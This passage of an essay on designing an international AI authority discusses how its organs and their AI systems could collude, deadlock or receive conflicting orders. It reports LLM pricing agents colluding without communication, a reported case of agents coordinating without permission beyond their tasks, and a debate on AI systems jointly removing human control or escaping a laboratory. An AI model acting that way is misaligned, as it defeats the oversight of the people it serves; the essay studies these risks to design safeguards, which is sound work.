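Four systems with entirely different weaknesses would still be useless as checks if the organs agreed not to use them against each other. Such an agreement is collusion when it harms the states that the organs serve. Blocs of states could collude by placing friendly people in every organ, and officials in different organs could trade favours. The AI systems might also cooperate against all the officials. A treaty that prevents one of these kinds of collusion might not prevent the others.

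### One bloc in several organs

Madison expected officials to defend the branch they worked in. *Separation of Parties, Not Powers*, a 2006 article by the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, argues that American politicians mostly defend their party instead. A member of Congress gains little by obstructing a president from her own party, since voters will judge them together. So Congress checks the president when the other party controls it ("divided government") and tends to help him when his own party does. According to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, Levinson and Pildes think that even the courts act as a meaningful check only under divided government. *Political Parties, Voting Systems, and the Separation of Powers* extends the argument to other countries, where party and electoral systems can unite branches that the constitution separates.

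States in an AI authority would have the same opportunity as parties. One state could sit on the council, vote in the assembly, nominate a judge and lend engineers to the secretariat, and its delegates, the judge and the engineers might all take advice from the same government.

Suppose the authority has 100 member states, 15 council seats and 15 judges, and the assembly fills each post in a separate vote by simple majority. A bloc of 51 states could then win all 30 posts and probably choose the director-general too. Each organ's AI system would obey its own organ, but all four organs would have the same aims.

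Giving blocs seats in proportion to their size would help. The 51 states would get about eight council seats, two short of the ten votes needed for an order in the Northland example. They would also get about eight judges, a majority, so the court needs further protection. The International Court of Justice has 15 judges with nine-year terms. States elect five of them every three years, and a candidate needs a majority in both the General Assembly and the Security Council. If a bloc won every seat under similar rules, it would have five judges after the first election and ten after the second, three years later. Staggered elections would therefore delay a takeover of the court, but would not prevent one by a bloc that kept winning.

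The dismissal of José Bustani from the chemical weapons organisation gives some idea of how separate votes in different organs are. Support for removing him was similar in the council (43%) and in the full Conference a month later (49%), but only the Conference dismissed him. The council needed the votes of two-thirds of all its members, so abstaining had the same effect as voting no, whereas the Conference did not count abstentions. The voting rule seems to have mattered more than the organ. The case is an imperfect example of bloc voting, because the largest group in the council and almost half of the Conference abstained. Few states were willing to oppose a major contributor.

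The European Union had a clearer case of states protecting each other. Its treaty allows governments to suspend a member's voting rights for seriously breaching the Union's values, but only if all the other governments first agree that there is a breach. The Commission began this procedure against Poland in 2017, and the European Parliament began it against Hungary in 2018. Each of the two governments said it would veto sanctions on the other. The governments never voted on sanctions against Poland, and the Commission dropped the case in 2024 after a change of government there.

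The EU's Court of Justice was harder to block. In 2021 it ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for continuing to operate a disciplinary chamber for judges. The court has one judge from each member state and decides by majority, so two friendly governments could not stop it. A bloc that can paralyse one organ may be too small to affect another, as long as the organs use different voting rules.

Blocs are also less united than they look. *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers* (Elinson, 2023) argues that the party-based view underestimates fights within parties. States have similar divisions. A country's foreign ministry may want to protect an ally while its AI safety agency wants the ally inspected. If the ministry chooses the council delegate and the agency chooses the seconded engineers, the delegate and the engineers may not act together. Blocs change with the subject, too.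 The United States and the European Union disagree about global governance of AI, but both objected to Russia's draft resolution in November 2026.

AI could reduce these divisions. A government with a capable system could compare every draft in all four organs with its national position and send its people in each organ consistent advice within minutes, which few foreign ministries can do now. An organ's human staff might notice that its decisions had begun to follow one capital's wishes and object. An AI system that obeys the organ's majority would have no reason to do so unless the treaty let the minority use it too, for example by giving any three council members the right to put questions to the council's system and publish the answers.

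### The price of an official's silence

Officials can collude without belonging to the same bloc. A state that has broken the rules could pay the office that found out. Jean Tirole, a French economist, modelled this in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, a principal employs a supervisor to watch an agent. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that would hurt the agent, which he can hide but cannot forge. The danger for the principal is that the agent will pay the supervisor to hide it.

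In a simplified version, the culprit loses *D* if the supervisor reports the breach, so the culprit will pay up to *D* for silence. The supervisor gets less than the culprit spends. The culprit may have to disguise the money as a consulting contract or a job for a relative, which is worth less to the supervisor than cash. Both also risk being found out, and neither can sue if the other breaks the deal. If each dollar the culprit spends is worth *k* dollars to the supervisor, with *k* at most 1, silence is worth up to *kD* to the supervisor. The principal can keep the supervisor honest by making a report worth at least *kD* to him.

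If *D* is 100 and *k* is 0.5, the reward for reporting has to be at least 50. If *k* falls to 0.2, a reward of 20 is enough.

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, find that splitting tasks and monitoring among several self-interested regulators can protect against capture, because each regulator then has less discretion to abuse. In the simplified version, division lowers the effective *k*. Suppose the council's staff has a 60% chance of independently finding and reporting the breach that the secretariat knows about. The secretariat's silence would then save the culprit only 40% of the time, so it is worth 40 to him instead of 100. Half of a payment of 40 gets through, so the secretariat's official can expect at most 20, the same as if *k* had fallen from 0.5 to 0.2.

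The saving depends on the culprit not knowing who has the evidence. If he learns that the council's staff has found nothing, the secretariat's silence is worth 100 to him again, and a reward of 20 is too small to stop him from buying it. If he learns that both have the evidence, he can buy the silence of both. Matching a reward of 20 costs him 40 for each, or 80 in total, which is less than the 100 he would lose. To prevent this, the authority would have to offer more than 25 to whoever reports first, so that matching it for both would cost him more than 100. The organs should therefore not know what evidence the others hold, at least until each has lodged its own findings. An official who knows can also sell that information.

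Laffont and Martimort's result applies to "safe" offers, which the regulated firm would accept whatever its private circumstances. It does not cover riskier offers, such as one that only a guilty state would accept.

The model assumes an outside party who pays for the rewards and wants the truth. For the authority, this would be the member states, but one of them is the culprit and others may be its allies. The reward could also do harm. Judges should not earn a bonus for each violation they confirm, and an official with a capable AI system could forge evidence, which Tirole's supervisor cannot do. A larger reward would increase the temptation to accuse an innocent state, which is a good reason to lower *k* instead.

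One way to lower *k* is to let more outsiders watch. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) compares two mandates for a regulator, and which is better depends on how wasteful collusion is and how well watchdogs supervise the regulator. A regulator may side with the industry, but a public hearing gives advocacy groups a chance to change the proposed rule. An authority could similarly let any state comment on a decision to drop a case, but states would first have to receive the decision and its reasons.

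The authority can also deter collusion by planting fake offers. Suppose one in five offers that reach an official comes from the authority's own investigators, and he loses a career worth 200 to him if he accepts one. If a real offer is worth 50, accepting an offer gains him 0.8 × 50 = 40 on average and loses him 0.2 × 200 = 40. He would therefore gain nothing on average by accepting, even if there were no reward for reporting offers.

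### Negotiators that can prove their promises

Secret deals lose much of their value because the parties distrust each other. The culprit can't be sure that the official will stay quiet, and the official may doubt that the second payment will come. AI systems that negotiate for them might remove much of this distrust.

The secure chips described earlier could certify facts about a model without revealing the model. They might also be able to certify that the council's system will support the courts' budget next year if the courts dismiss a certain case. Each side could check the other's promise before acting on it, without a written agreement that could leak. The systems could also exchange hundreds of small favours that look like ordinary business, such as slightly faster approvals, which auditors would struggle to add up.

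If this raised *k* from 0.5 to 0.9, the reward needed to keep a single supervisor honest would rise from 50 to 90. With two supervisors whom the culprit could bribe together, it would rise from 25 to 45. As *k* approaches 1, the reward needed for a single supervisor approaches everything the culprit stands to lose. For a state hiding a dangerous AI project, that could exceed the authority's entire budget.

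One reply to this argument is that the authority could restrict its chips to certifying a published list of facts, so that no one could use them to verify a private bargain. But the organs also need the chips to keep their information private from each other, and the privacy that stops the secretariat from reading the judges' questions would also hide a deal between the judges and the council. Sealed logs that the assembly's auditors open a year later might be a compromise, if the deal could still be reversed by then.

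The other reply is that honest organs can make binding promises too. If the secretariat's system automatically sent every finding above a certain confidence to all four organs, the director-general could not sell silence about those findings, whatever *k* was. This seems to me the stronger reply, but it works only while nobody in the director-general's office can change the threshold.

### High prices without a deal

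Some collusion needs no payment or promise. Economists have studied this kind mostly among sellers who set prices repeatedly and can see what their rivals charge.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, gives a typical example with four sellers. If they compete, each charges about 1.33 and earns 0.08 a round. If they all charge the monopoly price, about 2.05, each earns 0.20. A seller who then undercuts the others at 1.50 earns 0.34, while the other three drop to 0.08. Suppose the others respond by charging the competitive price forever, so the undercutter also earns 0.08 from then on. If each seller values the next round at a fraction *δ* of this one, keeping the high price is worth 0.20/(1 − *δ*), and undercutting is worth 0.34 + 0.08*δ*/(1 − *δ*). The high price is better whenever *δ* is above 0.14/0.26, or about 54%. Patient sellers can therefore keep prices high without speaking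 to each other, provided they expect undercutting to start a price war.

In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer showed that language models can collude without communicating. They had GPT-4 agents run two competing firms for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The agents could see recent results and leave themselves short notes. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and often wrote in their notes that they were concerned about price wars. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that a prompt stressing long-run profit led to much higher prices than one reminding agents that lower prices sell more. Neither prompt told the agents to collude, but both led to prices above the competitive level. The agents given the first prompt already understood that lower prices sell more, so the wording seems to have changed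 how they approached the game rather than what they knew.

Later experiments tested whether the effect survives when the agents differ, which matters to an authority that might buy four different systems. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and changed one thing at a time. Two agents with long-term goals charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one agent had only short-term goals, and to 7% when one had less access to its rival's past prices. An agent that can't see its rival's prices can't reliably notice undercutting, so it can't credibly threaten to punish it.

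Adding sellers also eventually brought prices down. Three agents charged 36% more than the competitive price, four charged 11% more, and five charged 3% more. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one still produced prices 21% above the competitive level, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. An authority whose courts had a weaker system than its council should not assume that the difference would keep the two systems from colluding.

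Lee's own experiment used the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, set to minimum reasoning. Four agents played 200 rounds in each run, and Lee ran each of 11 combinations of agents 20 times. Lee measured collusion as the share of a monopoly's extra profit that the sellers captured. Four Claude agents captured 79%, four Gemini agents 72% and four DeepSeek agents 24%. Four GPT agents captured none, because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying.

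Mixing the models did not reliably reduce collusion. Mixed groups that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, colluded more than the corresponding single-model groups. Only the group with one agent from each company colluded significantly less than the average single-model group. In the mixed groups, Gemini kept prices high while DeepSeek and Claude charged slightly less and earned more. So one system could start the collusion while others gained most from it, and an investigator who looked for the beneficiary might suspect the wrong system. It is hard to know how far this applies to stronger models, which may be better both at colluding and at recognizing that they shouldn't.

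The evidence is mixed on whether telling agents not to collude helps. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction. But Lee describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, with 90 repeats of each condition, in which a written prohibition did not reduce collusion between pairs of agents and an external enforcement mechanism did. A clause forbidding systems to trade favours would be easy to add to every system's standing orders, so an authority may as well include one, but it shouldn't rely on it.

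The comparison with sellers applies to an authority's organs only if their systems gain from going easy on each other. The authority could easily create such an incentive by accident. If it judges each system by how rarely another organ overturns its work, every system does better when they all approve each other's work, just as every seller does better when they all charge high prices. A system that starts objecting will soon meet objections to its own work. The treaty could avoid this by never scoring systems on agreement. The rule that each system lodges its findings before it sees the others' would also help, because it has a similar effect to hiding past prices.

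### AI systems against all their principals

The agents in these experiments did what their owners wanted, at customers' expense. AI systems might instead cooperate against everyone meant to command them. Törnberg recounts that in July 2026, many of the AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation coordinated without permission and pursued aims beyond their assigned tasks.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in a 2022 post that people can prevent collusion even among AI systems much more capable than themselves. He restates an older version of the case in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. Drexler thinks it is a mistake to imagine advanced AI as a group of beings who will naturally side with each other against humans. People can divide a large task among many specialised systems. Some compete to propose plans, others look for flaws in them, humans choose among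 them, and further systems carry out the chosen plan and monitor the work. No single system has to be trustworthy, because the arrangement makes deception likely to fail.

He lists six conditions that make collusion easier. A four-organ authority would meet most of them by default:

| What makes collusion easier | In a four-organ authority | What could make it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Four systems | Several systems in each organ |
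| Partial collusion is enough | Two systems suffice if an act needs only two consents | Any one system's objection goes to all the states |
| Similar participants | Probably one base model | Different developers and opposed tasks |
| Free communication | The systems exchange drafts and evidence all day | Fixed forms, sent through channels that auditors read |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | The same systems deal with each other for years | A fresh copy, with no memory, for each case |
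| Everyone knows all of this | The treaty and procedures are public | Secrecy about which system reviews which case |

A plot is more likely to be exposed when more systems could reveal it. If each system has an independent 20% chance of exposing the plot, four systems would all stay silent 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time, but 20 would all stay silent only about 1% of the time. Copies of one model would tend to make the same choice, so 20 copies might be little better than one.

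Critics who expect superintelligent AI to be extremely dangerous reply that very capable systems will find a way to cooperate if they all gain from it. Suppose two systems each value controlling the future at 1 and being switched off at 0. If they remove human control together and then toss a coin for who takes over, each can expect 0.5, which is better than being switched off. If each also valued the other's victory at -1, the coin toss would be worth 0 on average, and they would gain nothing by cooperating. But nobody knows how to train two systems to have exactly opposite aims, and anything less leaves them something to gain from a deal. The critics add that the systems may be able to predict each other well enough to cooperate without communicating, while humans can't predict them well enough to join the bargain.

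Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach requires something close to a proof, and that general claims about smart entities don't provide one. Others defended him by noting that the example omits the reward for honesty. If the system that exposes the plot stays in service, and values this at more than 0.5, it does better by exposing it. With 20 systems competing for one prize, each could expect only 0.05 from the plot, and any of the other 19 might expose it first.

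Staying in service may not matter to an AI system as keeping a job matters to an official. Törnberg notes that operators can copy or replace agents, which makes reputation a weaker constraint on them. A system with goals beyond its own survival might accept being switched off if another system would continue to pursue those goals. A system has more reason to expose the plot if the others have different goals, which is another argument against using four copies of one model.

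One middle position accepts Drexler's view for large, carefully designed groups, but holds that two very capable systems playing against each other would almost certainly end up colluding. An authority with one system per organ would be much closer to two systems than to a large group. The critics also see a drawback in training systems to catch each other's deceptions, because the systems have to become good at thinking about deception. The courts' system, which would look for abuses by the council's system, is an example.

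Most of the remedies in the table also hamper ordinary work. A fresh copy of the judges' system for each case would have no record that the council's system misled an earlier copy last year, so the judges' staff would have to keep that record and decide what to show it. Fixed forms may leave no room for the unusual detail that explains a violation. If any system's objection goes to all the states, a faulty or captured system could flood them with objections.

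Investigators could use planted offers to test AI systems as well as officials, and could easily repeat the tests. They could send the courts' system a message that appears to come from the council's system, offering to approve its next request in return for a favourable finding. As with the planted cases, passing would prove little, but failing would be more useful because the judges would not need to follow the system's reasoning to see that it had accepted a bribe.

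## Deadlock and conflicting orders

Even organs that don't collude can fail the member states through deadlock or conflicting orders. If every organ must consent to an order, one refusal can block it in an emergency, but if each can act alone, they may give an AI system opposite orders within the same hour. Requiring more organs to consent makes conflicting orders rarer but deadlock more common.

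### Who gains when nothing is decided

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a "veto player" as anyone whose agreement is needed to change a policy. In the United States, the president, the House and the Senate are veto players. In a coalition government, each party is one. Tsebelis calls the set of outcomes that could replace the current policy its "winset". The winset shrinks when there are more veto players, when their aims are further apart, and when each is more united internally. If it is very small, no large change can happen.

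Tsebelis notes that the more exact starting point is the default outcome, which is what happens if the players fail to agree. The default is usually the current policy, but it doesn't have to be, and changing the default can change the result completely.

Suppose the council, the assembly and the secretariat must all agree on how many AI chips a company may run without inspection. The limit is now 100. The council, where chip-producing states have many seats, wants 90. The secretariat wants 30 and the assembly wants 20. Each will accept any limit that is closer to its own preference than the default. If the limit stays at 100 without an agreement, the council will accept only limits between 80 and 100, so the other two must settle for a limit in that range. Now suppose the treaty makes the limit fall to 0 if the three miss a deadline. The council prefers almost anything to 0, while the assembly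 will accept nothing above 40, so the new limit has to be between 0 and 40. The organs' preferences are the same, but delay now favors the assembly instead of the council.

The organ that drafts the proposal also has an advantage, because it can pick its favourite point in the winset. With a default of 100, the secretariat would propose 80 and the council would propose 90. If the secretariat's AI system wrote every draft, the secretariat would always have this advantage, though it would be smaller when the winset was narrow.

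For Tsebelis, whether stable policy is good or bad depends on whether the policy is worth keeping. In AI, a rule can become weaker without being changed. Scher and colleagues point out that models trained with a given amount of computing become more capable as training methods improve. A fixed limit on computing therefore allows more powerful models every year unless the authority agrees to lower it.

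Deadlock may also give power to people who were never meant to have it. Tsebelis expects judges and officials to act more independently when lawmakers find it hard to pass anything, presumably because lawmakers can't easily correct them. While a council argued about how to interpret a rule, the secretariat's system would still have to apply it to hundreds of sites, and the system's interpretation could become the established one.

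### How many organs should have to agree

Organs that want the same thing can still reject a good proposal by mistake. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies how the arrangement of decision-makers affects such mistakes. When two reviewers work in series, a project needs approval from one and then the other. When they work in parallel, a project that one rejects can still go ahead if the other approves it.

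If two reviewers each independently approve a project with probability *p*, it passes with probability *p*² when both must approve (review in series) and 1 − (1 − *p*)² when one approval is enough (review in parallel). Parallel review accepts more good projects and more bad ones. The two probabilities differ by 2*p*(1 − *p*), the chance that the reviewers disagree, so choosing an arrangement means deciding what to do with disputed projects.

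Suppose each organ independently approves a warranted action 90% of the time and an unwarranted one 20% of the time. Two organs will disagree about 18% of warranted actions and 32% of unwarranted ones. If the two kinds of proposal are equally common, a disputed action is unwarranted 64% of the time. The authority should drop it unless missing a warranted action is much worse than taking an unwarranted one.

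*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends this to committees where at least *k* of *n* members must approve. The chance of approval is the sum of the chances that exactly *k* members approve, exactly *k* + 1, and so on up to *n*. If three of the four organs must consent and each approves a warranted action 90% of the time, the action passes when all four approve (0.9⁴ = 65.6%) or exactly three do (4 × 0.9³ × 0.1 = 29.2%), for a total of 94.8%.

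The table shows this for all four rules. The last two columns use the earlier formula for shared errors. In those columns, the systems respond identically in 56% of cases, to match the correlation that Hossain and colleagues found among three leading models.

| Consents needed | Warranted actions approved, independent errors | Unwarranted actions approved, independent errors | Warranted actions approved, shared errors | Unwarranted actions approved, shared errors |
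|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 65.6% | 0.16% | 79.3% | 11.3% |
| Three | 94.8% | 2.7% | 92.1% | 12.4% |
| Two | 99.6% | 18.1% | 94.2% | 19.2% |
| One | 99.99% | 59.0% | 94.4% | 37.2% |

With independent errors, requiring a fourth consent blocks 29 more of every 100 warranted actions and fewer than 3 more of every 100 unwarranted ones. If the two kinds of proposal are equally common, unanimity is better than three consents only when an unwarranted action does more than 11 times as much harm as a missed one, which might be true of copying an AI system's weights out of the building. Two consents are better than three if a missed action does more than about three times as much harm as an unwarranted one. A single consent is best only if a missed action does more than 114 times as much harm, which could be true of failing to stop a training run that might produce an uncontrollable system.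 These thresholds change if most proposals are unwarranted. If nine in ten are, unanimity is better once an unwarranted action does about 1.3 times as much harm as a missed one.

The choice of rule matters less when the systems share errors. As in the earlier calculation, even unanimity then lets through about 11% of unwarranted actions. Unanimity also causes less deadlock because more warranted actions pass, but only because the systems make the same mistakes more often. The break-even figures do not change in this model, because every rule gives the same result when all four systems respond identically.

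The organs might also change their standards to suit the rule. In a model by Sah and Stiglitz (1985), reviewers choose how strict to be, and those working in parallel choose to be stricter than those working in series, who know that somebody else will check the same project. An organ that knows three others must also consent might likewise approve orders too readily. If each organ approved 95% of warranted actions and 40% of unwarranted ones, all four would approve 81% of the warranted actions and 2.6% of the unwarranted ones.

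In an emergency, if four organs each need a day to review an action and they work one after another, a warranted action takes four days. If they start together, it takes one day, but all four have to do the work even when the first would have refused. AI systems make the extra work much less of a burden, so an authority could start all the reviews at once.

Sah and Stiglitz assume that everyone in the organisation has the same aims. In an authority, a bloc that controls one organ might use it to refuse every action against the bloc's members. Unanimity would then approve no warranted actions against them, while the three-consent rule would approve 73% and the two-consent rule 97%. A rule that looks best when every organ is honest can therefore be a poor choice if the states expect a bloc to gain control of one.

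### Vetoes at the Security Council and the World Trade Organization

The UN Security Council has the best-known veto. A decision on substance needs nine of its 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it. *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) lists 320 vetoes up to 7 April 2026, which blocked 265 proposals. The seven draft resolutions that permanent members vetoed in 2024 were the most since 1986, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026). In 2025 there were four vetoes. Russia cast two against amendments to a resolution on Ukraine, and the United States cast two against drafts on the war in Gaza. *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025) records that each American veto defeated a draft that the other 14 members supported. (The UN's own list, the Dag Hammarskjöld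 Library's *Security Council*, omits the Ukraine amendments and so shows only two vetoes for that year.)

Such counts probably understate the problem, because states often don't bring a draft to a vote when they expect a veto.

The UN Security Council's votes on Western Sahara in October 2026 show how a default can produce a result that neither side proposed. The UN had kept a peacekeeping mission there for 35 years, and its mandate was about to run out. The United States proposed to end the mission in April 2027, replace it with a political one and endorse Moroccan sovereignty. Russia vetoed this draft, which had 11 votes in favour (*Russia Vetoes US Sahara Draft Backed by 11*, The Rio Times, 2026). The Council then voted on a Russian draft to extend the mandate for a year, which failed without a veto because it got only three votes, with one against and 11 abstentions. The mandate was therefore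 due to expire the next day (Lederer, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, 2026), although both drafts would have kept the mission going for at least six more months.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) lost its appeals court because one government blocked appointments to it. The court, called the Appellate Body, had seven members, three of whom heard each appeal. Governments appointed members by consensus, so any one government could prevent an appointment. The United States complained that the body was exceeding its powers and blocked new appointments from 2017. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members ended, and the remaining one could not hear an appeal alone.

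The WTO had removed a different veto when it began work in 1995. Under the older trade rules, a state that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. Under the new rules, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, opposes it. However, a ruling can't take effect while it is under appeal, and the appeals body now has no members, so a losing state can delay a ruling indefinitely by appealing. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after losing a case to the European Union over its ban on exporting nickel ore.

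In 2020 the European Union, China, Canada and several other members set up an interim arrangement that sends appeals between them to arbitrators. Its first award came in December 2022, in a dispute between Colombia and the European Union about frozen fries. The arrangement works among states that accept it, but the United States has not joined, and a state outside it can still appeal to the empty court.

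Tsebelis's argument helps explain the quarrel. WTO members rarely reach consensus on new rules, so a government that disliked the Appellate Body's interpretations had little chance of changing the rules, but it could still veto appointments.

If an AI authority's court lost its quorum, the court's AI system would either stop working, if it accepted only orders signed by a quorum of judges, or keep following its last standing orders with no judge supervising it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) avoids this gap by keeping judges in office until their successors arrive. Although that rule benefits any state that likes the current judges and wants to delay an election, it keeps the court open.

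### Ways out of a deadlock

Expiry dates on rules force the organs to revisit them. For chips, Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the old rules, but they warn that with only three blocs, any two could still refuse an extension to extract concessions from the third. If one signature were enough to extend the rules, a state could approve stricter ones in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. They suggest that chips could instead fall back on a permanent, restrictive set of rules that would allow most ordinary uses but block work on more powerful AI. They think this would be very difficult to build at first.

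An authority could set a different default for each of its powers. If the council failed to renew a mandate, inspections and monitoring could continue while the power to impose new sanctions lapsed. This would avoid what happened to the Western Sahara mission, but a state that wanted less monitoring would object to the treaty from the start.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used an automatic default to reverse the effect of the veto. If a party to the agreement complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a veto would bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany made the complaint in August 2025, and the 30 days ran out in September.

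The mechanism worked as designed, but states still disagree about whether the sanctions are in force. In September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American draft on the experts who would monitor the sanctions, although 11 members voted for it (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). An automatic default can settle the law without a vote, but carrying it out may require further votes, which the losing side can block.

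The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets its Director-General act before the council agrees. If waiting would be a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the limits on training, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. The changes need the council's approval to last beyond 30 days, and any council member can veto it.

This works well when the council is slow to decide. If the United States and China need three weeks to study alarming evidence, the stricter limit protects them both in the meantime. It works poorly when members disagree, because the old limit returns on day 31 and a member that prefers it only has to wait. The draft also does not specify whether a council member could veto an emergency change on the first day. Nothing in the article prevents the Director-General from issuing the same change again on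 day 31, which could make a temporary power permanent.

The treaty could keep the emergency limit in force until a majority of the organs ended it, but an overcautious or captured Director-General would then gain from deadlock. As a compromise, the treaty might let the courts extend the limit once, for another 30 days, if they found the evidence of danger was real. The emergency power also covers only general limits, so it could not get round a veto on a surprise inspection.

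An authority could limit vetoes to grounds defined in advance and allow appeals against them. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that research institutions should have this kind of veto over military uses of their work. It relies on precedents and a simple model with assumed numbers, so it is weak evidence that such vetoes work. In the authority, an organ that refused an inspection would have to name one of the treaty's grounds. The courts could overrule a refusal that didn't fit any of them, though a determined bloc would probably find a ground that fitted.

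Since 2022 the UN General Assembly has met to debate each veto in the Security Council. *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the Assembly discussed the veto on the Iran experts on 1 October 2026. These debates publicize a veto and may embarrass the states that cast it, but they do not overturn it.

### Would AI negotiators help?

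AI systems could draft proposals for the organs and test them on each other. This could help if the organs have not yet found a draft that would satisfy everybody, but not if no such draft exists. Suppose one draft in 50 would satisfy everybody. Human delegates who try one draft a week would need about a year on average to find one. AI negotiators that test 100 drafts a day would have an 87% chance of finding one on the first day.

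In Tsebelis's terms, a negotiator can't enlarge the winset by searching it faster, but it could by adding other subjects to the deal. In the chip example, the council might accept a limit of 50 in return for more seats on the committee that licenses medical AI. Such trades can benefit the states, but organs can also use them to sell their consent, and a system that is good at finding the first kind will be good at finding the second.

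AI negotiators could make some deadlocks worse. A human delegate who calls an offer final may still change her mind, but an organ could instruct its AI system never to accept less than a certain amount and prove this to the other organs, hoping they would give way. If two organs did this with incompatible demands, neither system could compromise, even if a compromise would leave everyone better off. The organs would need people with the power to withdraw such instructions, but that power would make the demands less convincing.

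AI systems could save weeks when misunderstandings or slow drafting hold up an agreement. When a state prefers the default outcome, faster negotiation gives it no reason to agree, so changing the default should do more than improving the negotiators.

### When two bodies give opposite orders

Three court cases show what happens when organs disagree about who has the last word.

France and the Soviet Union refused to pay for UN peacekeeping forces in the Middle East and the Congo. The Soviet Union argued that the General Assembly had taken decisions that belonged to the Security Council. The Assembly asked the ICJ whether the costs counted as expenses of the UN, which members must pay. In its 1962 opinion, *Certain Expenses of the United Nations*, the court held by nine votes to five that they did. The Charter contains no procedure for testing whether an organ's acts are valid, so the court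 said that "each organ must, in the first place at least, determine its own jurisdiction". The court presumed that acts serving the UN's purposes were within its powers. It added that an expense could still be the UN's even if the wrong organ had acted.

The Soviet Union and others still did not pay after the opinion, and the Charter takes away the vote of members who fall two years behind. To avoid deciding whether to enforce that rule, the Assembly conducted almost all the business of its 1964–65 session without voting.

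The Lockerbie cases brought the Security Council into conflict with the ICJ. In 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The United States and Britain wanted Libya to hand over two suspects. In March 1992 Libya asked the court to protect what it saw as its right, under a treaty on aviation crimes, to prosecute them at home. Three days after the hearings on interim protection ended, the Council ordered Libya to comply and imposed sanctions. The court refused Libya's request by 11 votes to 5, because members' obligations under the UN Charter override those under other treaties.

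In 1998 the ICJ decided that it could hear the case because Libya had filed it before the Council's binding order. A Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands later tried the suspects, and the parties dropped the case in 2003, so the ICJ never decided whether it could overrule the Council. An AI system that obeyed whichever order was newest would have let the Council prevail by issuing an order during the case.

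In the Kadi case, a court refused to give way. In 2001 a Security Council committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets as the Council required. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze on his assets in 2008 because he had never been told the evidence against him and had no effective way to challenge it. The court said it was reviewing only the EU's regulation, not the Council's resolution. European governments still faced conflicting orders, since the UN required them to freeze the money and their court had struck down the law they used to do it.

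The judges left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The European Commission gave Kadi a summary of the reasons and listed him again. The EU courts annulled that decision too, with the final judgment in 2013. By then the UN had removed him from its list, and the Security Council had created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal. The conflict led to a better procedure, but this took years, and banks and officials had time to consult lawyers before doing anything irreversible.

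### Which order an AI system should obey

An AI system that receives conflicting orders from two organs may act on one of them within seconds. Its choice could depend on accidents of its training, such as a tendency to follow the latest message or the one that sounds most urgent. Whoever trained the system would then have decided, perhaps unintentionally, which organ outranks the other. The states would do better to rank the organs in the treaty, build that ranking into every organ's system, and test the systems on simulated conflicts before using them.

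Two hypothetical conflicts show the difficulty. In one, the council orders the secretariat's system to cut power to an undeclared data centre, and the courts order it to leave the power on until they have heard the owner. In the other, a dangerous AI system has escaped from a laboratory, and the secretariat's system is blocking the networks it spreads through. The assembly's auditors suspect that somebody has tampered with the secretariat's system and order it to shut down, but the council orders it to continue.

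*The court prevails.* This ranking settles the data centre case, and an innocent owner gets a hearing before losing money. Judges also have to give reasons, which makes it harder for them to secretly act for a bloc. But a guilty owner could use the days before the hearing to finish a training run. The ranking does not settle the escaped system case, because neither order comes from a court. The authority would need judges on call who could rule within an hour or two, and those judges would have to rely heavily on the courts' AI system.

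*The order to stop prevails.* Engineers like this rule because a machine can follow it without understanding the dispute, and because people can usually resume something they have stopped. But it doesn't settle the data centre dispute, in which the council orders the computers to stop and the courts order the council to stop. The treaty could define "stop" as halting the authority's own action, and then the courts would win. But if any organ can halt any action, the rule amounts to requiring the consent of all four organs. Judging by the table, honest organs would then block about a third of warranted actions, and a bloc that controlled one organ could block all of them.

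In the other conflict, obeying the order to stop would let the escaped system spread. For a body whose purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, doing nothing can be the most dangerous choice. An attacker who knew that stop orders prevail would only need to persuade one organ's system to send one.

*Humans decide.* People can weigh facts that the treaty's drafters never imagined, and the Kadi case shows that they can find a compromise neither side had ordered. But the treaty has to name these people, and they would outrank all four organs in the cases that matter most. They also need time to decide. If the escaped system doubled its copies every six hours, a panel that took a day would face 16 times as many. The secretariat's system would need a rule to follow during that day, so this ranking still needs one of the others in the interim.

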